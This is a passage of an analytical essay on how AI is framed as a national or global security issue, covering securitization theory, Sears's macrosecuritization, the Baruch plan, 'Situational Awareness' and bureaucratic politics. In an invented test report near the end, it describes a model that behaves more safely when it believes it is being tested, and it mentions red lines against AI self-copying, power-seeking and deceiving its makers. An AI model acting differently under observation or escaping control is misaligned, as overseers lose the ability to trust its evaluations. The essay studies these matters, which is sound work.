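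Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the extinction statement threat-based because its signatories spoke of extinction, urged action and compared AI to nuclear war. This classification is open to dispute. The signatories named no enemy, so the statement fits the risk-based form better. If careful readers can disagree about this one sentence, they will probably disagree more about a long report, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not mention having a second person code the texts independently.

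### Mandate, president or subject

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that a body's mandate shapes how its staff talk about AI. On this reading, defence and security bodies talk of threats because their job is to deal with enemies, while civilian departments talk of risks because they spend their time managing them. This is close to the theory of agency mission. When they compare the two documents, they say only that the difference "may reflect" mandates, but in their conclusion they say more firmly that institutional structures and political orientation "play a key role".

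Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider a rival explanation, that whether a document talks of threats or risks depends on the political orientation of the administration in office. Most of the threat-based documents dated from Donald Trump's first term, and risk-based ones were more common under Joe Biden. In 2019, for example, Trump signed an order with a section on protecting America's advantage in AI. But his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government dealt with security less directly, and they call the evidence for this explanation inconclusive.

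We cannot choose between the two explanations by comparing the commission's document with the executive order, because the two differ in both mandate and administration. They also differ in genre. The commission could only offer "preliminary judgments" and suggest actions, whereas a president uses an executive order to direct agencies, so one would expect the order to contain more about regulation whoever wrote it. The documents are also four years apart, and in that time the release of ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics.

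Most importantly, the documents had different subjects, and writers asked to cover defence will mention the military more often than writers given a broader subject. CNAS's *Artificial Intel* (2019), a comment from a Washington security-policy think tank, says the commission's task was to consider every way to develop AI for American security and defence needs. Biden's order opens with a much wider list of dangers, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, and puts national security last.

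Another text in the sample, Kelley Sayler's 2020 Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, supports this simpler explanation. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of its codings, four times the commission's share, and "adversary" made up 6.21%. The research service is nonpartisan, has no defence mission and works for Congress rather than the president. Neither proposed explanation therefore predicts this result, though a reader could predict it from the report's title.

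Mandates do work by giving each body its subject, as a defender of the mandate explanation could answer, but this makes the finding less interesting. The theory of agency mission also predicts that staff in two agencies will see the same problem differently. Testing this would require two agencies writing about the same subject, in the same kind of document, under the same president. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells could make few such comparisons because their 25 texts were spread over government, experts and the press.

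Events since the study count against a simple version of the administration explanation. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service, some of the tasks in Trump's AI order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the new order as promising to confront "any and all threats to our country". But the order only asks companies to submit their most powerful models for testing, up to 30 days before release, and they may refuse. Later that month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its compulsory licence order. The same administration therefore combined security talk with both a voluntary measure and a binding one within weeks.

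Organisations may also borrow each other's language, an influence that neither explanation includes. In *The collective securitisation of climate change*, Morsut and Rhinard (2025) analysed 388 United Nations and European Union documents from 1972 to 2023 and interviewed officials. They found that the UN first treated climate change mainly as a risk and that the EU learned this approach from it. Later, the EU brought talk of threats back into the UN. If organisations borrow language in this way, the wording of an AI document may partly reflect what its writers had recently read.

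To their credit, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells deliberately included some texts that did not fit their expectations. But they looked for government documents that already linked AI to security or risk, so their counts cannot show how common such talk is in government as a whole. They also studied what people said, not how audiences responded, so their evidence cannot show whether any securitizing move succeeded.

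### When nothing exceptional follows

In the original theory, securitization makes extraordinary measures possible. Risk-based securitization often leads to guidelines, monitoring and more research, so it is reasonable to question whether it should be called securitization.

Corry thinks the politics of risk is distinct from securitization. He calls it "riskification", with its own advantages and dangers, and argues that treating it as securitization would blur a useful concept. Von Lucke and colleagues prefer to loosen the definition of securitization, so that a danger need not be immediate or existential and a measure counts if people would not otherwise have thought it legitimate. They and Thomas Diez's other collaborators kept threat and risk within a single theory as they developed this work, and in the 2016 book *The Securitisation of Climate Change* Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann applied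 it to the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey.

The looser definition is attractive because "extraordinary" was never very clear. *Securitisation and the Environment* lists several possible meanings. A measure might be extraordinary because of what it does, because of how officials agreed on it, or because people had previously thought it illegitimate, as with the collection of personal data after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A reporting rule for AI companies could be extraordinary in how a government adopted it, even if its content was ordinary.

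Morsut and Rhinard warn that a loose definition may lead researchers to count any new practice as securitization. They propose three signs of risk-based securitization. Speakers describe lasting vulnerabilities instead of an imminent disaster, technical experts gain influence instead of political or military leaders, and officials use tools such as models, guidelines and risk assessments. These signs work well for telling risk from threat but seem less useful for telling risk from ordinary politics, since food inspectors also rely on experts, guidelines and risk assessments. In their three-country study, Rhinard and colleagues found risk-based securitization that officials presented as "business as usual". A sceptic could reply that the officials were probably right and that these cases were ordinary politics.

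Riskification, the quiet form, is still worth studying mainly because it can change who makes decisions. Barquet and colleagues examined how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepared for floods and other effects of climate change. All four treated the problem largely as one for technical management, which left less room to discuss its wider effects on society. Barquet and colleagues consider riskification no less worrying than the dramatic form, because a danger that is always present can justify indefinite control over people's lives. The same may be true of security work generally. Aanonsen and Augestad Knudsen, in *Riskification and the production of threat*, compared an American system for detecting intrusions into government networks with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme, and describe calculating and managing risk as the default in both fields.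 Once a measure becomes the default, it no longer looks exceptional, even if it would have shocked people when it began.

This is a good reason to watch risk-based measures closely, but it does not show that all of them are securitization. It seems better to treat "threat-based" and "risk-based" as descriptions of how people talk, and to ask separately whether the issue is still handled through ordinary politics.

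Biden's 2023 order shows why the two questions need separate answers. Its language was mostly about risk, and it sounds like ordinary politics. It required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to normal practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the document in which Congress received the order, describes it as taking additional steps to deal with a national emergency, which President Obama had declared in 2015 in response to foreign cyberattacks and later presidents had extended. American presidents keep many such emergencies in force for years, so the label is weak evidence of anything exceptional. Still, a researcher who coded only the order's vocabulary would have missed that it rested partly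 on emergency powers.

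## Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

The national emergency behind President Biden's AI order concerned only the United States, but many people who warn about advanced AI, including the signatories of the extinction statement, worry about all of humanity. These concerns can lead to opposite policies. A government that fears for its nation may hurry to build the most powerful AI before a rival does, but if it fears for humanity, it may prefer that nobody builds it yet.

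### Securitization above the state

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde expected most securitization to happen at the middle level of world politics, among states and other organised groups. These groups can easily present each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect individuals or the whole world has more trouble finding an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver re-examined securitization above the middle level and introduced the idea of macrosecuritization.

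A macrosecuritization ties many smaller security issues together and often ranks them below one large issue. During the Cold War, for example, the struggle between communism and capitalism overrode many local security concerns in Asia. Buzan and Wæver's other candidates were climate change, the campaign against nuclear weapons and the American-led war on terror. The concept covers more than protecting humanity, since a Cold War leader could speak for half the world against the other half.

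Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* describes four kinds of claim that can support a macrosecuritization. A speaker may defend an ideology that promises a better life to everyone, assert the superior rights of one group, protect the existing international order, or warn of a physical danger to humanity or the planet. The extinction statement is a warning of physical danger, like warnings about nuclear war.

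Vuori also points to a legal difference between nations and humanity. Most countries have laws on national emergencies, so a government that declares one usually gains special powers. When an international body declares a climate emergency, it draws attention but nobody gains comparable powers. Anyone who wants extraordinary measures taken for humanity has to persuade states to take them, and states have their own armies, budgets and voters to consider.

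Even the most powerful state cannot be sure of securitizing a threat above the national level. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies to treat terrorism as a global threat. But the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq went badly, and revelations about torture and surveillance damaged its reputation among its allies. In Indonesia, local leaders had fitted the Cold War fight against communism into older ideas about enemies of social order, but the war on terror never took hold there in the same way.

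### Why great powers fail to act for humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so often fail to deal with dangers that could destroy them all. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) argued that security policy should take humankind as its referent object, and that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse. His later doctoral thesis tried to explain why governments still treat them that way. Before he died in March 2023, Sears was hoping to turn the thesis into a book and had proposed a paper on superintelligence and great-power politics, according to the tribute *Nathan Sears*.

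The argument has four steps:

1. No world government can speak and act for humanity, so the great powers together decide whether anyone takes extraordinary measures on its behalf.
2. The great powers can understand a danger in two ways. In humanity securitization, the danger threatens everyone and calls for joint restraint. In national securitization, the main threat is another state, and the remedy is to be stronger than that state.
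3. When the great powers are rivals, the national version usually wins, because leaders fear the other state more than they fear the shared danger.
4. The measures that follow, such as building weapons and deterring the enemy, leave the shared danger in place and often increase it.

Sears called this outcome macrosecuritization failure. A case qualifies only if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, and states then do too little to reduce or remove the danger. An issue that nobody raised in these terms is therefore not a macrosecuritization failure.

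He looked at ten cases: the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. The three he studied in depth were atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. The choice is useful because the biological talks produced a treaty and the atomic talks did not.

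The thesis abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, gives three conditions that help decide which version wins: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the strength and interests of the people at home trying to persuade the government, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threat.

In Sears's record, governments had at least partial success with the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The ozone hole was probably the easiest of these, because no great power depended on the chemicals that caused it for its defence, and manufacturers found substitutes. These successes also suggest a different reading of the theory. Great powers may cooperate when doing so requires little sacrifice, and talk about humanity when they have already decided to cooperate. The language would then result from the decision rather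 than cause it. Sears's ten cases, most of them about weapons or the environment, cannot settle which reading is right.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Sears's cases include partial successes on nuclear issues, but *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) holds that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. A treaty that slows the spread of nuclear weapons can count as a success, or as a failure because thousands of weapons remain.

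### The attempt to control atomic weapons

The atomic case began with a national fear. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, because they thought Germany might build one first. The project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and some of the scientists now worried about an arms race with the Soviet Union. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping that all three countries could agree to control it together. The two leaders decided to keep it secret.

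After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, international control of atomic energy became official American policy. In January 1946, the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. Two months later, a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. They thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from building bombs, because a country could use much of the same equipment for both power stations and bombs.

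President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. In June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", where "quick" means living. This was a macrosecuritizing move because Baruch named humanity as the referent object, described a threat to its survival, and asked states to give up part of their sovereignty. He also asked the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over punishments for countries that broke the rules.

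The talks broke down largely over who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then agree on controls. Each side would have had to trust the other between the two steps. The Soviets also objected to losing their veto, since the United States and its allies could outvote them. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

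Sears's three conditions fit these events fairly well. The war had left two very strong states, only one of which had the bomb, so the distribution of power was unsettled. The scientists who favoured international control had lost influence to soldiers and diplomats. On the leaders' beliefs, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the need for control and finds that Stalin seems never to have considered it.

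The role of language in this case is less clear. Baruch spoke of humanity in public, and the plan still failed. A realist could say that no choice of words would have persuaded Stalin to accept an American monopoly, even a temporary one. A defender of Sears could answer that the Americans had already chosen the national framing when they kept the bomb secret from an ally, and that by 1946 Baruch's language no longer matched what the Soviets saw the Americans doing. If so, the important audience was the Soviet leadership, which judged Baruch partly by the American nuclear tests at Bikini.

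### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

The 2026 article builds on Sears's work to give two reasons why nuclear weapons still exist eighty years later. The first is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it would be fairly easy to control, but people do not yet agree that it is dangerous. By the time they do, armies, companies and alliances depend on it, and it has become hard to give up. In 1946 many scientists and some politicians thought the bomb endangered humanity, but there was no consensus. By the time the danger was widely recognised, both superpowers had built their defence around nuclear weapons.

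The second reason is that rare disasters get less attention than they should, even when they would be enormous. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars less frequent, but if deterrence ever fails, the war will be far worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is 1% a year. The risk is about 4% over a president's four-year term, but over a century it is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the danger on to the next, which has the same reason to wait.

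Voters do not seem to make this calculation deliberately. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that they might well die in a nuclear war, but most do not list it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and colleagues found that Americans thought nuclear war was in the distant future and that they could do nothing about it.

Uchaev and Kvartalnov put more weight on the system of sovereign states. An attempt to protect humanity from nuclear weapons usually turns into an attempt to change that system, as Baruch's proposal on the veto did. Policy makers who work within the system prefer to "eternalize" the danger, meaning they come to believe humanity can live with it indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov found this in the atomic talks of the 1940s and again in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. Their explanation is gloomier than Sears's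 because rivalry between particular countries can fade, but the division of the world into sovereign states is unlikely to end soon.

AI could become locked in for similar reasons, though the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist, whereas some researchers think humanity has to survive the danger of superintelligence only once, because people would be safe if the first such system had the right goals. But making AI safe may be a long and untidy process, with the risk returning with each new model. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder. Each new rung brings them five times as much money, but if anyone reaches the top, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top, so a climber who cares mostly about the near future will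 always be tempted to take one more step.

The early stage of the Collingridge dilemma may also be ending for AI. American military and intelligence agencies are already adopting frontier AI, and the more their work depends on it, the harder it will be for a president to accept a limit on the most capable models.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) is a clear example of national securitization applied to AI. Aschenbrenner thought companies might build AI able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that such systems could then improve themselves very quickly, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the American government to take over AI development in a single national effort he called the Project.

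The referent object is mostly the United States, and at times the "free world". The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. The word "existential" appears seven times. Three of those uses concern a race with China, and only one clearly concerns the danger of AI to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure, but Aschenbrenner also said he worried most that China or another adversary would steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, just before the intelligence explosion.

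Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI and argued that a lead over China was the best protection against it. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but a country one or two months ahead could not. He also believed that everyone would be better off if democracies built superintelligence first, so his argument was not simply nationalist. In Vuori's terms, it resembles an ideology that promises a better life to all. As the Cold War showed, such an ideology can easily turn into the defence of one side.

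Soon after the essay appeared, a critic used Sears's theory to argue that the essay would help cause the race it described. A project of this size would need huge amounts of public money, which a government would probably provide only if it believed the nation's survival was at stake. Without that belief, superintelligence might arrive later, and a pause, which Aschenbrenner had dismissed in a few words, would sacrifice less than it seemed to.

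The critic also doubted that a government would use its lead to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued without a German rival, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union although the United States was ahead. Officials who had been told for years that the nation's survival depended on speed would have to change their minds just as victory seemed close. In the theory's terms, Aschenbrenner's plan requires the same people to securitize AI rapidly and then desecuritize it rapidly.

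Another objection is that the American project could provoke a war. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China's leaders came to believe this too, they might attack before the project was finished. But the same fear could make an agreement easier. Unlike in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, neither country has superintelligence yet and neither can be certain of winning, so both might prefer to keep the present balance of power.

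Readers raised several objections to this critique, the most precise of which was about its logic. The critic had argued that national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure and is therefore dangerous by definition. One reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. The critic agreed that the wording was poor and that states might sometimes deal with a danger effectively even though macrosecuritization had failed. This weakens the fourth step of Sears's argument. To show that national measures make a danger worse, a researcher has to measure the danger separately rather than infer it from the absence of a humanity frame.

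Other readers asked what the alternative was. One thought a pause or a global agreement faced too much political opposition, and that national security officials might be the only people able to persuade Republicans to take AI risks seriously. The critic answered that Republicans care about other things too, and that pessimism about the best option was no reason to choose one of the worst. Another reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had not considered the alternatives properly but still thought the essay was more likely to be right about what to do.

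Much of this disagreement depends on how long it would take to learn to control superintelligence, a technical question that cannot be answered with securitization theory. Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could probably do it within months if they had a sufficient lead. If he is right, a lead is valuable to everyone. If the problem would take decades, a lead of a year or two helps very little, and the race is the greater danger.

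### The scientists' alternative

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five "red lines" for AI. They said an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people who made it.

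Aschenbrenner and these scientists both believed that AI might soon become extremely powerful, but they named different threats. In the Beijing statement, the danger comes from AI systems and people who misuse them, and neither the United States nor China is the enemy. The scientists recalled that researchers and governments on both sides of the Cold War had worked together to avoid nuclear catastrophe. At a meeting in Venice that September, they asked each country to set up an authority to detect and respond to serious AI incidents. They also proposed an international body to ensure that states adopt basic precautions, such as registering the most capable models.

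The statements resemble the atomic scientists' campaign of the 1940s, with two advantages. Their signatories spoke before anyone had built superintelligence, so no country had to give up a weapon it already owned. They also included prominent Chinese researchers from the start, whereas Bohr had to ask Western leaders to approach the Soviets. But Chinese scientists have limited freedom to criticise their government in public, so their signatures may be weak evidence of what they would say if their government chose to race.

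The governments in Washington and Beijing are the audience that matters, and their acceptance has been modest. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This fits the scientists' approach, because an accidental nuclear launch would threaten both countries. But the agreement committed neither president to give up anything he was known to want, and there is no clear evidence that the dialogues led to it. The statements are therefore a macrosecuritizing move that the great powers have not accepted. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells noticed the same unresolved tension between national and global framings in the American texts they studied.

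### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears's article of the same title, warn that the choice between protecting a nation and protecting humanity is not simply one between a selfish frame and a generous one. Whoever claims to protect humanity has to decide who belongs to it and what counts as its survival. Powerful people have excluded others from humanity as "savages" and used violence in the name of civilisation. Even a speaker who includes everyone may hide that some people cause much more of the danger than others, and that some would suffer much more from it.

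Hobson and Corry also doubt that a national idea of security can be applied to the whole planet. A state's government has the authority to order emergency measures, but humanity has no government, so the most powerful states would probably take on that role. The result could be what Hobson and Corry call "the practices of a global security elite" working within existing hierarchies. They are especially concerned about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a world with very dangerous technologies might need surveillance of everyone on Earth. If any possible condition for a future catastrophe counts as a threat, there is no obvious point at which to end the surveillance.

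The Baruch plan gives this criticism some support. Baruch spoke of a choice between the living and the dead, but his plan would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs until other countries had submitted to controls. A Soviet official could reasonably have thought that the talk of humanity served an American interest. Vuori similarly argues that leaders who speak of global security can appear to lack the national interest that is explicit in talk of national security.

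China's leaders use this language too. Xi Jinping speaks of a "community of a shared future for humankind", and has said that no country can solve a global problem alone. Vuori argues that such language lets China tell a consistent story about its values while its position among the major powers changes. Xi's claim may still be true, but a government can talk about humanity for national reasons, so a researcher should check whether the speaker is also willing to accept limits.

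Others question the goal of survival itself. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, observes that nuclear-armed states have made survival depend on a threat of total annihilation. A politician who says "survival" may therefore be defending deterrence. Lewis Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, would share the goal of survival but believes that humanity's security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons.

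These criticisms apply mainly to what happens after an audience accepts a warning about human extinction. The critics do not show that such warnings are mistaken, and Hobson and Corry credit Sears with raising questions that other researchers on existential risk had ignored. A proposal that names the body in charge, limits its powers and gives weaker countries a vote would answer much of the criticism, though such a body would be slower in an emergency.

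### When national measures help everyone

The history of biological weapons suggests that national security policy can protect humanity, although Sears's argument is sometimes taken to mean that such policy always harms it. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, largely for national reasons. The country already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from a cheaper kind of weapon that poorer states could copy. The decision nevertheless made everyone safer and helped to bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. But the convention gave states no reliable way to check on each other, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

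After the Cold War, the US Congress paid to guard and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. It acted in the American interest, because a stolen warhead might have ended up in an American city, but one could also have ended up in Moscow. The measure worked because both governments feared theft and neither had to describe the other as the danger.

A national AI measure is likely to help other countries when it reduces a threat they share and the government can justify it without presenting one of them as the threat. A simple test is whether the government would be pleased if its rival did the same thing.

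Limits on help with biological weapons meet the condition well. If American companies stop their models from helping someone make a virus, people in China are safer too, and Chinese limits would protect Americans in the same way, because a pandemic would not stay in the country where it began. The American government should welcome the same limits in China, and officials in the two countries could compare their methods without revealing much of military value, as long as they kept the dangerous biological details secret.

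Guarding model weights is a more difficult case because it protects a national lead as well as humanity. Good protection keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists and criminals, and could also make it harder for the model to copy itself out of its developer's control, which the scientists in Beijing listed as a red line. Even the critic of "Situational Awareness" supported better protection and thought governments could arrange it through ordinary politics. But the United States would like China to guard its models against terrorists, though perhaps not against American spies. Other countries benefit if a government guards the weights and shares what it learns about making models safe, but they have a reason to hurry if it guards them in order to build more powerful models in secret.

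The June 2026 licence order for Anthropic's models fits the condition least well. It treated all foreigners as the source of the danger, even citizens of friendly countries. The order may well have prevented harm outside the United States too, by keeping a powerful hacking tool from foreign criminals. But if a Chinese order had shut Americans out of an equally capable model, American officials would probably have taken it as evidence of a race.

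The way a government justifies a measure can also limit what it does later. If officials defend the protection of model weights by pointing to reckless developers and thieves, they can invite China to join them without contradicting themselves. But if they have told Congress for years that the threat is China, they would find it much harder to ask it to approve an agreement with Beijing, even if both governments had come to fear the technology more than each other.

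## How an agency's mission shapes what it sees

Any agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing would have to get past the State Department, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, and officials in each would probably want something different from it. The study of bureaucratic politics starts from these differences.

### Allison, Halperin and Wilson

In March 1948 the heads of the American armed services met in Key West, Florida, to settle what the secretary of defense called "who will do what with what". The Air Force and the Navy both wanted nuclear bombers, while the Army and the Marine Corps argued over limits on their size. They reached an agreement, but the rivalry soon resumed, according to Andrew Imbrie's essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019).

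The best-known theory of such rivalries comes from a study of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). Allison, a political scientist, objected that scholars usually described a government as if it were one person choosing the best means to an end. He proposed that a government's actions may instead be the output of large organisations following established routines, or the result of bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal power.

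On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in western Cuba, which no U-2 had flown over for more than five weeks. Intelligence officials had decided early in October to look there, but the CIA and the Air Force then spent several days arguing over whose pilots should fly. This dispute over jurisdiction partly determined when President Kennedy learned of the missiles.

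People often sum up the bargaining view as "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that the position officials take on an issue depends on the post they hold. The saying is also known as Miles's law, after Rufus Miles, who worked in the American budget bureau in the 1940s. One of Miles's examiners persistently criticised an agency's spending, then took a job at that agency and soon defended it.

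The examiner may simply have wanted to protect a new employer's budget. Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, describe a less calculating influence, an organisation's "essence", which is its dominant group's view of what the organisation is for and what abilities it needs. Pilots were the dominant group in the American Air Force, and Allison's list of outcomes that the service always tried to avoid included any year in which the number of pilots failed to grow.

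In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) applied a similar idea to civilian agencies, such as the Forest Service and the Social Security Administration, as well as the military. Wilson argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, and that it has a sense of mission when staff at every level share and approve of that culture. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), an essay on the book, explains that front-line workers define the culture through what they do and the habits they pass on. If so, a minister will need much longer to change an agency's mission than to rename the agency.

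An official who is bargaining may exaggerate a danger from AI to bring in money, while an official with a strong sense of mission may overlook one in good faith.

### How a danger becomes nobody's job

The mission explanation can be set out in five steps. The military examples come from Allison.

1. A president or legislature gives an agency a vague instruction, such as to make AI secure. Officials have to decide for themselves which harms count.
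2. They interpret the instruction in terms of the work they already do. People who license exports, for example, will tend to ask which foreigners might get hold of a model.
3. The agency hires people who are good at that work, promotes them for it, and judges its own success by it. Organisations can become very attached to such measures. Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4%, yet the service protested because its share of total defence spending had fallen.
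4. Managers set up channels for the information that the core task requires, and staff train for standard scenarios. The Air Force's Tactical Air Command prepared for combat between aircraft, and went on doing so even though supporting ground troops in Vietnam was the likelier task.
5. Staff quickly notice dangers that fit the core task. Other dangers reach nobody with the time, skill and authority to deal with them.

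The American licence order of June 2026 is consistent with the second step, because the Commerce Department already ran a system of export licences. But a White House worried about foreign governments could have chosen the same tool, so the order is only weak evidence that the department's mission explains the choice.

Officials may know about a danger and still carry on as usual. By 7 December 1941, Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the American Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning and a report that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. Yet the fleet at Pearl Harbor did much the same that day as the day before. Allison thought the Navy's routines explained this better than incompetence or conspiracy.

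Warnings can also get lost within a single agency. Wilson distinguished front-line operators, managers who shield them from political turbulence, and executives who defend the agency's jurisdiction. An operator who tests AI models might notice something strange, but an executive preoccupied with a rival agency might never hear of it.

### One test report in three agencies

In an invented example, a developer tests a new model and sends the same report to three government bodies. A signals-intelligence agency intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, a standards body develops ways to measure technology, and an equality regulator enforces laws against discrimination.

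The report has three findings. The model wrote working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer) for 12 of the 20 flaws it was given. It refused dangerous requests more often when it thought it was being tested. When it ranked job applicants with identical qualifications, it placed those with foreign-sounding names lower.

Staff at the signals-intelligence agency start with the exploits. Some of their colleagues write exploits and others defend against them, so within a day they have asked for the code and classified their own analysis. The change in behaviour interests them too, but because they are used to dealing with adversaries, they first look for signs that someone has tampered with the model. They do nothing about the job rankings, which no unit in the agency is responsible for.

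The engineers at the standards body worry most about the model acting differently in tests, because that makes their measurements unreliable. They plan a workshop and start drafting a better test method. They also add exploits and job rankings to what they measure. They have no power to keep the model off the market.

Lawyers at the equality regulator turn to the job rankings and ask which employers use the model and whether any rejected applicants have complained. They forward the exploits to a cybersecurity agency and skip the change in behaviour because it looks too technical. Skipping it is a mistake even from their own point of view, because an employer could test the model for bias, get a clean result, and then use it in real hiring, where it discriminates.

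Each agency has acted sensibly. But the change in behaviour casts doubt on everything else in the report, since the model might be more dangerous or more biased outside the tests. Somebody should decide whether the developer should delay the release until researchers understand the problem, but none of these agencies has that task.

If a minister now announced that the model threatens the nation's survival, a securitization theorist would ask whether Parliament accepted the claim and what it then allowed the government to do. If the mission explanation is right, the lawyers at the equality regulator would still start with the job rankings. This explanation would be less plausible if staff in all three agencies put the same finding first, or if the intelligence agency set up a team on fair hiring.

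### A theory that can explain anything

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, complained that it was often hard to tell what Allison had assumed. They sorted models of government by the number of decision-makers, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison meant his routine and bargaining models to be distinct, but both could fall into the category of many imperfectly rational decision-makers with conflicting goals and incomplete information. Bendor and Hammond also thought the bargaining model had too many variables for anyone to work out what each contributed.

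The mission explanation can be misused in a similar way. If an intelligence agency ignores bias in hiring, a scholar can attribute this to its mission, and if the agency takes up the subject, the scholar can attribute that to its wish to expand. The reasoning can also be circular, when a scholar infers the mission from what an agency does and then uses it to explain the same behaviour. A researcher could avoid both problems by identifying the mission from evidence older than the AI work, such as the agency's founding law and the professions of its senior staff, and then writing down a prediction before looking at how the agency handles AI.

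Bendor and Hammond also separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. Officials with different goals have to bargain, while those who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it have more reason to show each other evidence. Some disagreements about AI may be of the second kind. An intelligence officer and a standards engineer can both want to prevent a catastrophe but disagree about whether a particular model could cause one. Better tests should then bring them closer together, but would probably not resolve a conflict over goals.

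Another complaint is that Allison made routines look worse than they are. Herbert Simon, on whose work Allison drew, thought that habits and the division of labour let people with limited minds do complicated things. Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have gathered information about the missiles or blockaded Cuba without routines. Similarly, in the example of the invented test report, the intelligence agency's narrow focus makes its staff good at judging exploits but also likely to neglect job rankings. A government that gave every agency every task might do all of them badly.

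Missions can also change, often through hiring. When environmental analysts joined the US Army Corps of Engineers, they asked questions about water projects that were standard to them but strange to the civil engineers. An intelligence agency that hired specialists in model behaviour might change in a similar way, provided its managers listened to them.

### Presidents and their appointees

A president appoints the heads of most agencies and can dismiss them, so it is unclear why agencies would have much independent influence. In 1972 Stephen Krasner argued that presidents choose people who share their values, and can make the bureaucracy present alternatives on any issue they give time to. Robert Art added that senior officials often agree anyway, as they did about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic. If Krasner and Art are right, the way American agencies treat AI should depend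 mostly on who is president.

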